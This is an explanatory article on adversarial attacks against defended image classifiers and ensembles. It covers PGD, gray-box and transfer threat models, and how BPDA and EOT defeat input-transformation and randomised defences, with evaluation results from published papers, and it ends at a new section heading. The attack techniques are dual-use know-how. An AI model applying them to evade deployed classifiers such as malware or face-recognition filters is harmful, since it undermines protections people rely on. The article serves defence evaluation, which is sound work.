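# Gray-box and transfer attacks on ensembles of defended image classifiers, and what pre-trained models contribute

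## What is a defended classifier, and what can an attacker know about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker can make such a network err by computing a small change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice. A change computed on one network also tends to fool other networks that do the same task, so an attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the target.

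Defenders have responded by training networks on such altered pictures, cleaning up pictures before classification, and building ensembles, in which several classifiers decide together. How well these defenses work depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Both sides can use pre-trained models, which are networks that somebody has already trained on a large dataset and often published. An attacker can practice attacks on one, and a defender who wants to save computation may build the defended classifier from the same model.

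### From logits to an attack

For a picture $x$ and weights $\theta$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes a list of $C$ numbers, $z = f(x;\theta)$, one per class. These are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_j)}$$

A loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is about 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, an attacker changes only the image to raise it.

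An adversarial example is a picture $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change $\delta$ to the original picture $x$ stays within a fixed perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. Most experiments impose the limit $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no single value in the picture may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour picture has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 4 becomes 4/255. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124 under a limit of 4/255, from 112 to 128 under 8/255, and from 104 to 136 under 16/255. These shifts are small, but the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels at once.

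Two datasets are common in the literature. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. For ImageNet, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the same perturbation limit as RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, which is 4/255. Work on CIFAR-10 commonly uses 8/255. Some research on transfer between models has allowed 16/255, which lets the attacker change the image much more, so success rates at different limits are not comparable.

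In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) treats the limit on how much an attacker may change an image as a convenience for experimenters, because an image with a small enough change keeps its true label and nobody has to label it again. He also warns that this setup is meant for basic research and is a poor model of most practical security problems, since a real attacker can submit any image.

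The standard way of finding adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss rises when that value increases slightly. The sign function keeps the sign of each entry and discards its size. The projection $\Pi$ brings any value outside the limit back within it.

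Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 2/255. A red value that was 120 in the original picture is 127 after some steps. Its gradient is positive, so the next step raises it to 129. That is nine away from the original, so the projection returns it to 128. A blue value that began at 40 is now 37, and its gradient is negative, so the step lowers it to 35, which is within the limit. Each step updates every value in the picture at once, and the attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

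PGD can stop at a picture whose loss is higher than its neighbours' but not the highest the attacker could reach. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, which led them to conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better. The experiments don't prove this, and they concern networks whose gradients are informative, whereas some defences are designed to make gradients uninformative.

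### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door guarded by face recognition has to be recognized as somebody with access, so an arbitrary mistake doesn't help. To make a PGD attack targeted, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

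Robust accuracy measures the defender's success as the share of all test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. The three measures are easy to confuse, so here are five invented predictions from one targeted attack.

| True label | Prediction without attack | Label the attacker wants | Prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | dog | dog |
| ship | ship | truck | aeroplane |
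| horse | horse | deer | horse |
| frog | frog | bird | frog |
| truck | car | ship | car |

The classifier labeled four of the five pictures correctly before the attack and two afterwards, so its robust accuracy is 2/5, or 40 percent. The attack changed two of the four correct answers, so its untargeted success rate is 50 percent. It produced the desired label for one of the four, so its targeted success rate is 25 percent.

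Papers use different denominators for attack success rates. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, that the evaluations they reviewed count only pictures that the target originally classified correctly. Djilani and colleagues instead count any change of prediction as a success and divide by the total number of pictures, which would give 2/5 in the example. Under either convention, untargeted success and robust accuracy add up to 100 percent if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures, but may not otherwise.

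Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Calculating the true value would require finding the worst permitted change to every image, which Djilani and colleagues note is computationally intractable in general. Researchers instead use the attacks they have, and a better attack would lower the measured accuracy.

### What makes a classifier defended

A standard model has no protection. A defended model has at least one, and the best established is adversarial training, in which the training procedure attacks the network as it goes and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

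$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent robust accuracy against an untargeted attacker with full knowledge of the network and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 64 percent when the attack came from another model. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reported robust accuracy of 54.08 percent for TRADES and 54.86 percent for MART, two newer training methods, on the same dataset and at the same limit, using a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack.

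Another family of defences processes the picture before it reaches the network, leaving the network's basic design unchanged. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, reducing the colour depth to three bits, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches taken from a million clean ones. Other defences use randomisation, so that the attacker cannot predict exactly which computation the picture will undergo. Defences often combine input processing with randomisation. The cropping defence averages the predictions over 30 random crops, and another of the 2017 transformations keeps a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits them.

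Input processing and randomisation can both hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes shattered gradients, where a defence includes a step that cannot be differentiated, from stochastic gradients, which change at random from one run to the next. Gradients can also explode or vanish in defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into another. PGD fails in all these cases, even though adversarial examples may still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) develops attacks for each kind. These attacks completely broke six defences presented at a single 2018 conference as able to withstand a fully informed attacker, including the transformations of Guo and colleagues, and partially broke a seventh.

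### How an ensemble reaches its answer

An ensemble of $N$ classifiers needs a rule for combining their outputs. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, set out the common ones. Averaging the logits gives

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_k^{(i)}$$

Averaging the probabilities applies the softmax inside each member first:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{(i)}(y=k \mid x)$$

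A majority vote discards everything except each member's predicted label $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ and counts:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}^{(i)} = k\right]$$

Li and colleagues show that these rules can give three different answers for the same picture. An ensemble of three members is enough for this to happen, as in this invented example.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
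| Logits of member 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Logits of member 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Logits of member 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Averaged logits | **2.33** | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.313 | **0.358** | 0.329 |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The fox wins the vote because two members narrowly rank it first. It loses badly on averaged logits because member 3 gives it −2, which lowers the average but makes almost no difference after the softmax converts it to a probability near zero. *HEDGE* (2026), which describes an ensemble for detecting AI-generated images, prefers averaged logits because the softmax compresses large differences and can hide disagreement between members.

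The same property can become a weakness under attack. Devvrit and colleagues combined a TRADES model, a MART model and a model trained with plain PGD by summing their logits, which picks the same class as averaging them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an untargeted attack with full knowledge of the ensemble left it with 51.9 percent robust accuracy, worse than the MART model alone. On the same adversarial examples, the TRADES and MART members were still right 65.5 and 66.8 percent of the time, but the PGD member was right 48.8 percent of the time, and its confident errors outweighed the other two. When the three models used a majority vote instead, they kept 57.4 percent robust accuracy under the strongest attack the researchers could devise.

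Part of the apparent gain in that last number may come from the difficulty of the attack, because a vote jumps from one label to another and has no gradient, so the attacker has to use a substitute. Averaging probabilities causes a milder version of the problem, since a saturated softmax has a gradient close to zero. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) addresses this by removing the softmax during the attack and using the margin between the correct logit and the largest other one. Its evaluation kept doubling the number of PGD steps until the accuracy stopped falling.

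An ensemble can also be random. In *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020), the defender draws each layer of the network from one of $M$ trained versions, which gives $M^L$ possible networks for $L$ layers. With three versions and five layers, the chance of drawing the network that the attacker used is 1 in 243. These low odds protect the defender only if an attack on one network fails on the others, which needs to be tested because the networks share layers and training data.

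### White-box and black-box attackers

A white-box attacker knows the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the weights and the defence, so they can run PGD directly on the target model. Goodfellow observes that in this setting the defender also moves first, and the attacker then adapts to the chosen defence. If the attacker had to move first, the defender could train on the finished attacks and would usually win.

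A black-box attacker cannot see inside the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights they hold, and submits it to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends trial images to the target and learns from the replies. The simplest version estimates the gradient by nudging each value up, then down, and comparing the scores. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for a single step on a 224 by 224 RGB image. More efficient methods nudge many values at once in random directions, or skip the gradient and keep whichever random changes help. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the desired wrong answer and move it step by step towards the original. Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries, for instance by starting the query attack from the surrogate's adversarial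 example.

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found the term "black-box" too coarse to compare them. They sort attackers by whether they can query the target before the real attempt, and by whether the target returns only the predicted label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes. They also record how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful surrogate.

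Sorting attacks this way exposed gaps in the published work. Commercial services often return scores for a few top classes, yet only one published attack was designed for this case. Suya and colleagues built a stronger one and tested it on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. An existing attack that used only the predicted label beat it most of the time, so the stronger attack was not making good use of the extra information. They also found no published attack for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

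Pre-trained models are hard to place in this scheme because an attacker who downloads a published network may have no images but still benefit from the millions used to train it. Suya and colleagues therefore count the quantity of the attacker's own data as zero and grade its quality by the surrogate's training data. An attacker with a good public model thus knows a good deal about the target's data without having seen any of it.

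### What "gray-box" means

An attacker with partial knowledge falls between these two and is usually called "gray-box", but there is no agreement on which knowledge is missing. Goodfellow lists several things an attacker may or may not know, under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", and complains that papers use even "black box" for different amounts of access. The table compares the usage of Guo and colleagues with that of Sharma (2021), in *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses*, and Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*.

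| Setting | Architecture | Weights | Defence | Training data | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | usually | not needed; the attacker has a copy |
| Gray-box, Guo and colleagues | yes | yes | no | not specified | none |
| Gray-box, Sharma, first version | no | no | not specified | yes | none |
| Gray-box, Sharma, second version | yes | no | not specified | yes, in the experiments | none |
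| Gray-box, Vivek and colleagues, same network | yes | only from earlier in training | yes | yes | none |
| Black-box, transfer | no | no | no | varies | none |
| Black-box, with queries | no | no | no | varies | yes |

In one ImageNet experiment by Guo and colleagues, the attacker had the defender's network, already retrained on cropped pictures, and lacked only the cropping step applied at test time. The network still labelled 41 to 50 percent of the pictures correctly, depending on the untargeted attack, compared with 65 percent without an attack. This experiment limited the change to the pictures differently, by its average overall size, which was 6 percent of the size of the picture, measured as Euclidean length. Guo and colleagues call this setting gray-box and, a paragraph later, white-box. The second label is an understandable slip, since the attacker lacked only one item, but that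 item was the defence itself. Later attackers who took account of the transformations defeated them.

Sharma's attackers know much less. One has the training data but not the architecture, and the other knows the architecture but not the weights. On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD with full knowledge cut ResNet20's accuracy from about 92 to 4 percent, while examples computed on three other architectures left it at 69 to 78 percent. Examples computed on another ResNet20 with different random starting weights cut accuracy from about 85 to 74 percent, compared with 27 percent for the attack with full knowledge. The small perturbation limit helps to explain why both partial attackers did poorly. Sharma sets it at 0.03 on standardised pixel values, which, read literally, is only about 2/255 on the ordinary scale, a quarter of the customary limit for this dataset.

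The same paper uses "grey-box adversarial training" to mean training on attacks generated from the network's current state, which most researchers would call adversarial training. Vivek and colleagues use the name for a different method, which saves copies of the network at intervals during training and mixes adversarial examples from these older copies with examples from the current network.

Their reason for doing so came from what they call gray-box attacks, which use saved copies of a partly trained network as surrogates. They attacked networks adversarially trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), using untargeted FGSM examples from every stage of training. Across a range of perturbation limits, examples from early copies did more damage than examples from the finished network, even though an attacker with outdated weights knows less than one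 with the current weights. This happened because training had made the finished network's gradients misleading. Goodfellow describes the same symptom under the name of gradient masking, where the white-box attack fails but attacks generated on other models succeed. Whenever an attacker with less knowledge does better, the white-box result overstates the defence's robustness.

Djilani and colleagues use "gray-box" for any partial knowledge of the target. This is the most sensible definition, as long as one always states what the attacker doesn't know. Ensembles allow more kinds of partial knowledge, because an attacker may know some members and not others. The tests of the ensemble defence SHIELD use four threat models.

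### Published models, cloud services and devices

A defender who publishes a model should expect a white-box attacker, since anybody can download the weights and usually the code. Guo and colleagues studied the case where a defender adds a private processing step in front of a public network. What happened to their defences suggests that keeping such a step secret gives little protection once attackers allow for it. Djilani and colleagues cite similar work, in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when attackers ignored it, but attacks designed with it in mind overcame it easily.

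A cloud service keeps its model's weights private but answers queries. Google's image service chooses from tens of thousands of labels, and Google has little reason to return a score for each. Clarifai, another provider, returned scores for at most 200 classes when Suya and colleagues wrote. Rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion push the attacker towards fewer queries and better surrogates. In the extreme case, the attacker relies only on public models, which is the setting that the defence PubDef assumes. Sometimes the attacker cannot make any trial queries. For example, someone trying to get malware past a victim's classifier may get one attempt and no reply.

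An attacker may be able to compute gradients for a model that runs on a phone or another device, even though the file formats made for such devices often don't support this. In *ModelObfuscator* (2023), standard tools converted unprotected models from TFLite, a common mobile format, into the research framework PyTorch, where the gradient-based attacks FGSM and PGD worked as usual. Scrambling the file stopped the conversion tools then available from working, but this is weaker protection than keeping the weights secret, since someone may write a better tool. Even if the scrambling holds, the owner of the device can query the model as often as they like. The same is true of a model encrypted inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the processor, which Suya and colleagues give as their clearest example of unlimited query access. In that case, the attacker may also see the scores for every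 class.

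## How is an ensemble attacked when everything about it is known?

An attacker who has every member of an ensemble, and knows the rule that combines them, can treat the whole ensemble as one large network. Averaging the logits is ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient of each averaged logit is the average of the members' gradients:

$$\nabla_x \bar{z}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x z_k^{(i)}$$

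PGD runs on this gradient as it does on a single network's, although each step takes about $N$ times as much computation. The defender therefore gains real protection only if no permitted change fools enough members at once.

Since a majority vote has no gradient, the attacker computes the attack on a smooth substitute, such as the sum of the members' losses, and then checks the result on the real vote. For a targeted attack with chosen label $t$, the attacker lowers

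$$L_{\text{ens}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p^{(i)}(t \mid x)$$

Each member's term in the gradient of this sum has a factor of $1-p^{(i)}(t \mid x)$, so the attack concentrates on the members that still give the chosen label a low probability. A member that gives it a probability of 0.99 has almost no influence on the next step, while one that gives it 0.05 has nearly full influence.

Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on five ImageNet classifiers, two of which had adversarial training. Using 1,000 pictures and targeted attacks, they began by attacking one of the adversarially trained members alone. At 4/255 it returned the chosen label 97.6 percent of the time, and the other four never did, even when the limit rose to 16/255. A defender who stopped there would have thought the ensemble safe. The attack on the summed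 loss gave these success rates, in percent:

| Limit | Inception V3 | Inception V4 | Inception-ResNet V2 | Inception V3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet V2, adversarially trained | Vote of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 95.6 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 92.5 | 32.2 | 83.0 |
| 8/255 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 94.4 | 53.5 | 96.9 |
| 16/255 | 100 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 66.6 | 99.8 |

At 4/255, two members resisted about two thirds of the attacks, but the attacker didn't need their votes. Three votes for the chosen label always win, and two can be enough if the other members disagree. When Addad and colleagues left Inception V4 out of the calculation, the attack still won the vote 96.9 percent of the time at 16/255.

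### Rounding, randomness and masked gradients

Ensembles often contain processing steps as well as networks, and some of these steps have no useful gradient. For example, reducing the colour depth to three bits leaves eight levels about 36 apart. Values of 120 and 121 both become 109, so the derivative there is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* deals with this by a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real processing step $g$, but pretends when computing the gradient that $g$ is some smooth function close to it. If $g$ changes the picture only a little, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing at all:

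$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at 109 and applies it to the original 120. If it is positive, the value climbs to 128 under a limit of 8/255, and 128 rounds to 146. The step that hid the gradient has turned a change of 8 into one of about 36. (A value of 110 can't reach the next level, so the attacker gains nothing there.)

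The approximation should be used only in the gradient calculation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using it in the forward calculation too makes the attack many times less effective, or completely ineffective. This may explain why Addad and colleagues gained almost nothing by replacing JPEG compression with a set of smoothing filters in both calculations. At 16/255 and a JPEG quality of 80, their targeted success rate was 20.5 percent with the replacement and 20.4 percent without it.

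A random step needs a different remedy, because the gradient from one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

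Here $T$ is the distribution of random transformations and $K$ is the number of draws per step. One ImageNet defence from 2018 randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8 percent accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero with perturbations of about 8/255 and reached 100 percent targeted success, even when an attack counted only if it succeeded on all ten random draws.

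The summed loss helps again when the attacker isn't sure whether the defender uses a certain step. Addad and colleagues attacked Inception V3 behind a smoothing filter and succeeded 95.4 percent of the time at 4/255, but the same images worked only 3.2 percent of the time without the filter. They then attacked the filtered and unfiltered networks together, as two members of an ensemble, and succeeded 98.4 percent of the time with the filter and 99.9 percent without it. Filters helped the defender more when all five classifiers had them. An attack that allowed for both possibilities fooled the filtered vote 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.9 percent for the unfiltered vote.

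Gradient masking is the hardest obstacle to notice, because the attack runs without errors on misleading gradients and the measured robust accuracy is high. To get around it, attackers remove the suspect component while computing the attack, use a loss that doesn't saturate, or take many more steps. They then test the resulting images on the complete defence.

### Do weak defences add up?

Defences that each stop some attacks might together stop nearly all of them if their weaknesses differ. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on three combinations, with an attacker who knew everything about the defence.

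The first defence was feature squeezing, which classifies a picture three times: as it is, with reduced colour depth, and after a median filter. It rejects the picture if the three answers differ too much. Another, called specialists+1, has one classifier for all classes and two specialists for each class, one trained on the classes that attacks tend to confuse with it and the other on the remaining classes. Disagreement among these classifiers is a sign of an attack. The last defence combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it.

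He et al. set no perturbation limit and instead searched for the smallest change that works, measured by Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1. They judged a combination of defenses by how much larger it forced that change to be. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits.

| Combination | Dataset | Attack | Change needed without the defence | With its strongest part alone | With the full combination |
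|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | untargeted | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | targeted | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | not specified | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on every picture. Against specialists+1, the general classifier and every specialist that covered the attacker's chosen label even voted for it unanimously. On CIFAR-10, the pictures that beat feature squeezing produced less disagreement on average than unaltered pictures (0.168 against 0.225).

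On CIFAR-10, fooling the full version of feature squeezing took a smaller change than fooling one of its parts, colour-depth reduction, alone. This is surprising, because a picture that gets past the combination must be misclassified in much the same way with and without reduced colour depth, so it should normally beat colour reduction alone as well. The search against colour reduction alone relied on random restarts and probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. All the figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed.

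He and colleagues describe the changes as small, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where a length of 0.601 corresponds to a typical change of about 3/255 per value. On MNIST, a length of 4.76 corresponds to about 43/255, so feature squeezing made the attacker's changes much more visible on that dataset. But most of the increase came from colour reduction, and the combination added only 23 percent.

He and colleagues attacked the three detectors together by adding an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier. The logit for this class exceeds all others whenever any detector flags the input, so the attacker had only one network to fool and could treat the extra class as one more output to avoid. The researchers also found that images made to evade one detector evaded another at rates from 18 to 96 percent. They suggest that this transfer explains why the combination was weak, but the low rates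 make it only part of the explanation. An attacker with full knowledge can optimise against all three detectors at once without relying on transfer.

Later designers tried larger collections. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines them by majority vote or another rule, on the reasoning that more variety leaves fewer shared weaknesses. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed attacks for a transformation-based ensemble and concluded that the ensemble was less robust than expected. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), Philippon and Gagné, the latter a co-inventor of specialists+1, still judged most ensemble-based defences vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

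### Ensembles of image transformations

Guo and colleagues also combined their transformations. In the fullest version, they gave image quilting half the weight, split the other half among ten random reconstructions of the picture, and averaged the predictions over ten random crops. With an Inception-v4 network, this version classified about 71 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly under each of four untargeted attacks, and 75 percent without an attack.

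These attacks were generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed each picture by an average of 6 percent of its Euclidean length, so the 71 percent measures resistance to transfer from a model without the defence. The ensemble also contributed little, which Guo and colleagues put at one to two percentage points. Their ResNet-50 results suggest that much of this was the usual benefit of averaging several predictions, because going from quilting alone to the full combination added 1.2 to 1.9 points under attack and 2.1 points on unaltered pictures.

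They expected the defence to hold against better-informed attackers because quilting and reconstruction are both random and hard to differentiate. They rejected the median filter because an attacker can compute gradients through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked the transformations one at a time, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods together against quilting and reconstruction. Even with the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to zero and targeted attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time, using a perturbation whose L2 norm was only 1 percent of the image's.

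That evaluation did not attack the combination. It relied on the finding by He and colleagues that ensembles are usually not much stronger than their strongest part. The inference is well supported, because an attacker can add the averaged gradients of the different transformations just as they would add those of different networks. One possible exception, given in a footnote, is that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't fully know how the defender does it.

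### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that builds an ensemble within a single network. The network is a ResNet152 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It receives four copies of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction. The defence uses these layers because when an ordinary attack changes the final layer's output from dog to car, most earlier layers still contain the features of a dog.

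A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits, so that no member dominates just because its logits are larger. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score from every member's score. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third highest when the members are layers of one network. In this invented example, an attacker has fooled member 3 completely.

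| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of member 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits of member 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Logits of member 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Averaged logits | 2.33 | **5.00** | 0.33 |
| CrossMax scores | **0** | −1 | −1 |

CrossMax prevents one confident error from deciding the answer, as it can under averaging. On CIFAR-10, three such networks combined kept 72 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 on 128 images, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. On CIFAR-100 they kept 48 percent on 512 images, about five points above the best model then on RobustBench. Pre-training made the defence easier to build but wasn't essential to the claim, since a smaller network trained from scratch reached 64 percent on CIFAR-10.

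Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident because, when they let an attack change a picture without a tight limit, the result looked to a person like the target class. Attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise, though attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce recognizable pictures too.

The example above also shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. The cat's score is zero because members 1 and 2 both rank the cat first, and it stays at zero if the attacker slightly lowers the cat's logit in either of them. The dog's score depends on member 2, so it doesn't change when the attacker makes progress against member 1. An attacker who follows the gradient of the final scores therefore misses most of the changes that would eventually change the result of the vote.

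*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it on 100 test pictures from each dataset. The main method was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute the attack on that version, and submit the resulting pictures to the real defence. The figures below are robust accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

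| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaging version, transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result for each picture from two such attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

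Removing CrossMax lowered the defence's score by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, the largest single drop on that dataset. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the score by 12.4 points, slightly less than the 13.3 points lost when PGD with 500 steps replaced AutoAttack. Randomness also explains part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, most of which disappeared once they fixed the random choices.

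The attackers had made a mistake of their own in an earlier version, which reported almost no remaining robustness. Their code ran up to 20 rounds of PGD and measured the perturbation limit in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error. The attackers acknowledged it, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

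Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers, under his own attack with the correct limit. The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the three-network combination behind the 72 percent claim, so the fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is a drop from 62 to 11 percent. Still, the published version lost most of its measured robustness to known techniques, so the larger version needs new evidence that is stronger than a preliminary attack by its own defender.

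Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in such tiny pictures, some "errors" are reasonable answers. But two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked like anything recognisable.

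### Checks that expose a false result

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a white-box evaluation has gone wrong:

- A transfer or query attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack.
- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.
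- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit, when it could replace the whole picture.

Thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, showed the first sign in its own published results. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 percent accuracy against its designers' white-box attack with perturbations of about 8/255, but only 67 percent when the adversarial examples came from another model. A BPDA attack later reduced its accuracy to 30 percent, below the 47 percent that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

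Passing these tests is weak evidence that a defence's gradients are reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, although some defences with masked gradients don't show them. "Ensemble everything everywhere", for example, responded as expected to attacks without a tight limit, but its gradients were still misleading at a limit of 8/255.

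A more direct check is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the original attack. Any failure is then due to the attack. The original evaluation code for "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this check only 60 percent of the time when Zhang and colleagues ran it.

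Attack code also needs checking. After an error in their own code, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence. This catches changes beyond the limit and ensures that any replacement used to compute the attack, such as the average in place of CrossMax, is left out of the final measurement.

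## Why does an attack made on one model work on another?

For small changes, a short calculation shows how much of an attack computed on a surrogate should carry over to the target.

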